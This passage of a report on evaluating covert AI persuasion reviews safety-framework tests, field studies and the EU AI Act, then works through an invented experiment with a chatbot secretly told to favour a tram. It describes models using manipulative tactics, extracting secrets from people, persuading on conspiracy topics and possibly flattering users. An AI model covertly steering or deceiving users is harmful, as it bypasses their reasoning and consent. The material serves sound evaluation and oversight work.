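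Users in that study objected to the answer in only 1.6% of conversations about politics, law and government, and asked for evidence in 0.22%. People who talk to a chatbot at home may therefore push back much less than people in persuasion experiments, though most ordinary answers probably contain little to object to.

Advice can also change what people do without much changing what they believe. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) gave some of about 4,000 Americans up to five minutes to discuss inflation and their finances with an AI assistant. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back. The conversations changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but had little effect on their explanations of inflation or their uncertainty about it. The assistant gave this advice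 openly, but a hidden slant could work the same way, so a long study of personal decisions should track what people spend, buy or sign up for, as well as their opinions.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world, because if it had, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it to visible effect. This is a reasonable argument against very large effects, but it does little to rule out small ones, because nobody could detect a 1-percentage-point shift among millions of users without a comparison group that used an unslanted chatbot.

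## Assembling and judging an evaluation

No single measure shows both that a user's belief changed and that the user didn't notice, so an evaluator has to combine several. Governments and AI companies already run large tests of belief change and manipulative tactics, but their main results are about what people believed or did, not what they noticed.

### What current evaluations measure

Gausen and her team at the UK's AI Security Institute divide influence into three capabilities: deception (deliberately misinforming a user), persuasion (convincing them to believe or do something) and relationship-seeking (encouraging them to treat the AI as a social partner). She ranks the ways of testing these from cheapest to most expensive: checking whether a model refuses to influence people, having it talk to simulated users, having expert testers attack it, monitoring real chats, and running randomised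 experiments with people, which she considers the gold standard.

| Capability | People | What they did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 16,000 | Played games in which they had an incentive to keep information from an AI | AI systems were better than humans at extracting secrets |
| Persuasion | 77,000 | Discussed politics with an AI | The best models moved opinions by 12 to 16 percentage points |
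| Relationship-seeking | 3,500 | Talked for a month with models that sought a relationship to different degrees | People enjoyed the AI less over time but wanted its company more |

The games come closest to testing covert influence, because a player who reveals a secret they had reason to keep from an AI has probably failed to recognise the AI or its goal.

Google DeepMind tests its models against a formal threshold. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets this threshold at the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to a degree that could cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory. A model could cross it whether or not users noticed the influence.

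Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test that compared 421 people who talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and free to use manipulative techniques, with 189 who read flashcards of common arguments. The test measured change in opinion and willingness to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the flashcards on most measures. It used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not do significantly better. As with any fixed-text control, the comparison shows only what the AI adds beyond the text. With groups of this size, a simple comparison of average opinions reliably detects only differences of about 0.25 SD or more. That may be sensitive enough for a threshold about severe harm, but not for detecting influence as slight as that of ordinary AI summaries.

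Later models have stayed below the threshold. In August 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reported some influence on beliefs and behaviour in human studies, but too little to reach even the lower alert level. It also warned that tests may not bring out everything a model can do. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Google's October report about that model, the company could not rule out that the model was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological risks and evading oversight, a list that did not include manipulation.

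The company has also released the materials for its human studies, so other evaluators can reuse them. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that across nine studies, the AI's success in one domain did not predict its success in another, and that it was least effective on health. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a chatbot's result on one topic, such as trams, holds for another, such as investments.

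Other developers treat manipulation differently. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists manipulation among the dual-use capabilities the company assesses. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to other policies. Anthropic has examined real conversations in Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude chats.

Outside researchers also test how often these companies' models try to persuade people, though these tests don't measure whether the attempts change anyone's beliefs. In August 2025, several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tried to persuade almost every time on controversial topics and conspiracy theories. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that newer GPT and Claude models had improved and that Gemini had got worse.

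### What European law asks

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, and its first ban concerns hidden influence. It covers AI that uses subliminal methods "beyond a person's consciousness", or methods that are deliberately manipulative or deceptive, if the aim or effect is "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group (Inside Privacy, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made (DLA Piper, 2025). The practice must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban applies only if all these conditions are met (Arthur Cox, *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

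The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission adopted guidelines on it two days later, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* describes them as non-binding. An evaluation could supply evidence on most of the ban's conditions.

| Condition | Evidence that could bear on it |
|---|---|
| A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | The chatbot's instructions, a comparison with the unmodified model's replies, and awareness measures |
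| The aim or effect of distorting behaviour | The instructions for the aim, and a costly choice for the effect |
| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | The disclosure test, and whether users change their minds on learning what the chatbot left out |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have made | Random assignment, though only for groups |
| Significant harm | Losses of money, health or safety, which measures of belief and awareness don't record |

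An opinion survey would do little to prove a breach, because the law concerns decisions. Measures of users' awareness are relevant but may not settle whether a technique worked "beyond a person's consciousness", because the tram chatbot's users read every word it wrote and were unaware only of how those words affected them. A lawyer would probably find it easier to argue that the technique was purposefully manipulative, since the company had told the chatbot to favour the tram.

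Commentators disagree about whether the ban requires intent to harm. According to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the guidelines require the provider or deployer of a purposefully manipulative system to intend significant harm. That is hard to reconcile with recital 29 in the Act's preamble, under which the harm need not be intended. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* likewise notes that lawmakers extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour even when that is not their objective. On this reading, an experiment that finds a harmful effect matters even if the company did not intend the effect. The tram chatbot would probably not be banned, because liking trams slightly more is not a significant harm.

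### One evaluation from start to finish

All the figures in this example are invented. Before recruiting anyone, the evaluator collects 100 replies from the tram chatbot and 100 from the unmodified model to check that the tram chatbot's replies are slanted. She then writes down that the primary outcome is average support for the tram on three questions, each scored from 0 to 100, and that the main comparison is between the covertly steered group and the unmodified group. Her plan treats all other outcomes and comparisons as secondary.

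She wants to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, or 2.5 points. By the earlier formula, this takes about 565 people per group if earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8. A yes-or-no choice needs more people, so she recruits 1,500 per group, or 6,000 in all, which is enough to detect a change of about 5 percentage points.

| Group | What its members do |
|---|---|
| Control conversation | Chat about travel with the unmodified model |
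| Unmodified model | Discuss transport with a model that nobody has told to steer |
| Covertly steered | Discuss transport with the tram chatbot |
| Openly steered | Discuss transport with the same tram chatbot, after learning that the company told it to win support for the tram |

A week before the chat, everyone answers the tram questions, mixed with others on parks, schools and taxes. Chance then decides their group, and they chat for about ten minutes. Afterwards the evaluator asks for responses in an order that gives away as little as possible:

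1. The opinion questions.
2. The choice of giving £1 to a group campaigning for the tram or one campaigning for bus lanes. She pays out one choice in ten, which costs £600 instead of £6,000.
3. A list of whatever thoughts came to mind during the chat.
4. Open questions about the study's purpose and the assistant's answers.
5. Whether the assistant was biased, and towards what.
6. How far the user's view moved, and what their first answer had been.
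7. Statements about the assistant's aims and tactics.
8. For a random half, optional scales for counterarguing and felt closeness. She leaves out transportation because the chatbot tells no story.

Two people code 600 transcripts without knowing which group each came from. A model judge codes the other 5,400 after passing a test on conversations it hasn't seen. They record which option each reply favours, which caveats it leaves out, and whether users repeat, concede or drop their objections.

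| Result | Control conversation | Unmodified model | Covertly steered | Openly steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the tram, out of 100 | 43 | 45 | 50 | 47 |
| Gave £1 to the tram group | 40% | 42% | 56% | 47% |
| Reported bias and named the tram | 1% | 5% | 10% | 70% |
| First answer as users remember it (really 42) | 42.5 | 43 | 45.5 | 43.5 |

The hidden instruction raised support by 5 points, with a 95% interval of about 3.9 to 6.1. Discussing transport with the unmodified model, instead of chatting about travel, raised it by another 2. Disclosure reduced the effect of steering from 5 points to 2, so more than half of the effect depended on users not knowing the aim or not having it in mind. A fifth group, given the unmodified model and a warning about it, would show how much of this drop came from general distrust. Steered users also misremembered their first answer by 2.5 points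 more than users of the unmodified model, so they had lost track of about half the change.

The share who noticed needs correcting for wrong answers. The openly steered group helps here, because its members had all been told the aim and 70% of them reported it. The earlier formula gives

$$a = \frac{0.10 - 0.05}{0.70 - 0.05} \approx 0.08$$

Steering changed the £1 choice of at least 14 people in 100, and about 8 in 100 noticed. Even if the chatbot influenced all 8, it steered at least 6 in 100 without their noticing. Allowing for sampling error alone, this minimum could be from about 2 to 11 in 100. It also assumes that 70% of those who noticed said so. That figure may be too high for users who have to spot the slant themselves, and if it were only 41%, the minimum would fall to zero. This is a realistic possibility, since few people in the book experiment reported bias even after a warning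 and labels. The disclosure result doesn't depend on this correction for underreporting.

To see at the follow-up how long the effect lasts, the evaluator has to leave some people unaware of it, but she also owes them an explanation. She tells a random half of each group everything at the end of the first session and the other half five weeks later. The first half learn their chatbot's instructions and rate the tram again before she explains what the chatbot left out, while the second half repeat their ratings with no new information. In the covertly steered group, support falls from 50 to 48 among those who learn the instructions and to 49.5 among those who don't. Learning the aim after the chat therefore removes about 1.5 points, half as much as learning it before.

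### What each measure contributes

An evaluator with less money could drop several of these measures. The table shows what she would lose.

| Measure | What it detects | Main error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions compared with a control group | Average change in stated belief | Demand effects, and repeated answers that hide a change | Hundreds or thousands of people |
| Costly choice | Influence on decisions | Imprecise, and open to other reasons for choosing | Payments and a larger sample |
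| Open questions about the study and assistant | Suspicion that nobody prompted | Many who noticed don't mention it | Time to code the replies |
| Bias question with naming | Whether users saw the aim or slant | Under-reporting and lucky guesses | Two questions |
| Estimated change and remembered first answer | Whether users noticed their own view move | Ordinary forgetting | Two questions |
| Persuasion-knowledge statements | Recognition of aims and tactics | General distrust of chatbots | A few minutes |
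| Disclosure before the chat | Dependence on concealment | General distrust caused by the warning | At least one more group |
| New rating after disclosure | Whether users stand by their view | Wish to look consistent | One question and a random split |
| Transportation scale | Immersion in a story | Unrelated to noticing | Four to six questions |
| Counterarguing scale or thought list | Silent disagreement | Low scores have many causes | A few minutes, plus coding |
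| Implicit and bodily measures | Associations or arousal | Weak or untested link to decisions | Special software or sensors |
| Transcript coding | Slant, tactics and spoken objections | Tactics barely predict belief change | Human coders and a tested judge |
| Follow-up | How long the effect lasts | Dropout | A second payment and later debriefing |

If she can afford only two groups, she should keep the unmodified and covertly steered ones, along with the opinion questions, the £1 choice and the bias question with naming. These show whether steering worked and give a rough idea of who noticed, but she would lose the evidence on concealment. The process scales are the easiest to drop, because they explain an effect but can't show that there was one.

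### Three patterns of results

The same evaluation could produce very different results. In these invented examples, effects are in points of support for the tram.

| | Depends on concealment | Unnoticed but endorsed | No effect of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertly steered minus unmodified | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Openly steered minus unmodified | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Unmodified minus control conversation | 1 | 1 | 5 |
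| Steered users who noticed | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Change on learning the instructions afterwards | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The evidence of covert influence is strong when the effect depends on concealment. In this case, users' beliefs changed, few users noticed, and most of the change disappeared if they learned the aim, whether before or after the chat. A company could hardly argue that its users would have accepted this influence anyway.

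In the second pattern, users' beliefs changed without their noticing, and they endorse the change when told about it. The influence is still covert, because users didn't recognise it when it happened. They may endorse the change because they found the arguments good or forgot their earlier view, but they may also not know what a fairer conversation would have included.

To find out, the evaluator can show them their original answers and the caveats about trams that the chatbot left out, then ask again. If support stays at 50, they endorse the tram even knowing the omitted facts. If it falls to 46, they had endorsed it only because they didn't know those facts. An evaluation that reveals only the chatbot's instructions tests how people respond to learning who wanted to persuade them, but not how they respond to learning what was left out.

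In the third pattern, the hidden instruction made no difference, yet both chatbots moved users 5 points further than a chat about travel did. Without that control conversation, an evaluator would have reported no influence. The unmodified model may have its own slant, accurate information about transport may favour trams, or people may like trams more after thinking about them for ten minutes. The evaluator can't separate these explanations by comparing the four groups. Even if that were possible, the evaluator would still need some idea of what people ought to conclude, or how they ought to reach a conclusion.

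### Why detecting influence doesn't settle whether it is harmful

A chatbot that quietly gets a smoker to think about quitting is influencing her covertly, whereas openly bullying someone into a bad investment isn't covert influence. Whether it is wrong to influence the smoker this way depends on what counts as harm. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind distinguishes process harms, where manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, from outcome harms, such as losing money. Its framework concentrates on outcomes. Someone who thinks people have a right to know what is steering them will object to the covert influence even if the smoker lives longer. Awareness measures can help assess process harm, but they can't determine how much that harm matters.

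*DeliberationBench* offers a way to judge influence without agreeing on which opinions are right. Its standard is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change in their views suggests what the public might think with more time and information. If a chatbot moves people in the same directions, that is some reason to think its influence is acceptable.

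Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which together covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and the behaviour of chatbots. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed a set of these proposals, and the rest chatted about travel.

Across the proposals, average changes after the chats tended to go in the same direction as changes after deliberation. This association was statistically significant for the political questions (*p* = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (*p* = 0.01), but not in the travel group. Finding a significant result in only one group doesn't show that the two groups differ, and the travel group's averages were noisier because it was only a third as large.

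The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after deliberation in the polls, but hardly changed after the chats (+0.03). Answers also became slightly more spread out after the chats, though not significantly more than in the travel group. The researchers suggest that models may tell users what they want to hear more than people with opposing views do, but they didn't test this.

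About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the chat had changed their views. Ratings are again a poor guide to influence, since the six models had similar effects on beliefs but users rated them quite differently. GPT-5 scored lower than the others on most ratings, such as how accurate and enjoyable it was.

The researchers raise several objections to their own standard. Someone has to choose the briefing materials and experts, so no poll is free of bias. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A chatbot might do better than a poll by providing a decisive fact that the citizens never heard, but it would then score worse on the benchmark. For these reasons, the researchers advise developers not to train models to match the polls.

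*DeliberationBench* also can't rule out covert influence by a chatbot with a hidden instruction, because it compares only where people's opinions end up. Suppose a deliberative poll on the tram had moved citizens 5 points in its favour. The chatbot that secretly promotes the tram would match this result exactly, even though it hid its aim and left out caveats that the citizens had discussed. The benchmark can help with the third pattern above, where nobody gave a hidden instruction, but it needs a poll on the same question, which few cities will have for a choice between trams and bus lanes.

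### Consent, debriefing and correcting beliefs

If an evaluator tells people beforehand how a chatbot will steer them, the study no longer tests covert influence. She can tell them that they will discuss local policy with an AI, that she will withhold some details until the end, and that they may stop at any time or withdraw their data once they know everything. They then agree to incomplete information, unlike the Reddit users who argued with AI accounts without knowing it. An ethics committee should judge whether the topic is mild enough for this. Google DeepMind uses an internal committee whose members and chair are academics from outside the company. The company is still working out how to test influence on deeply held personal beliefs, where, as King notes, people may be easier to sway.

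A successful experiment harms users by leaving them with a false or lopsided belief, so a vague thank-you message is not enough. For the tram study, the debriefing should tell users which chatbot they had, quote its instructions, and supply the caveats it left out. It should also show them their first answer, which they may have forgotten, and let them change their £1 choice. The evaluator should make clear that the facts in the chat were accurate, because users may otherwise distrust good information about trams.

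She also has to check that the correction worked. Users of the unmodified model learned something about transport and moved from 42 to 45, so the steered users should also end up near 45 rather than return to their first answers. If they stay at 48, the debriefing has failed. If they fall to 40, it has pushed them too far the other way, perhaps because they resent the company.

One rating on the day of the debriefing isn't enough, because the influence may return once people forget what they were told. Suppose 600 people in each half of each group come back after five weeks. The effect of steering is 2.6 points among those who had not been debriefed and 0.5 among those debriefed immediately, with a margin of error of about 1.7 for the latter. The debriefing seems to have helped, but some influence may remain, so the evaluator sends everyone the omitted caveats again.

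Leaving half the users uninformed for five weeks is defensible when the topic is a tram line that the city won't vote on soon. It would be wrong for a belief about medicine, or for the tram in the week of a referendum. In those cases everyone should get the explanation immediately, even though the evaluator then can't measure how long the uncorrected effect would have lasted. People who quit the study partway through also need the explanation, because they may have read most of the slanted conversation. They never reach the final page, so she should send it to them through the recruitment site.
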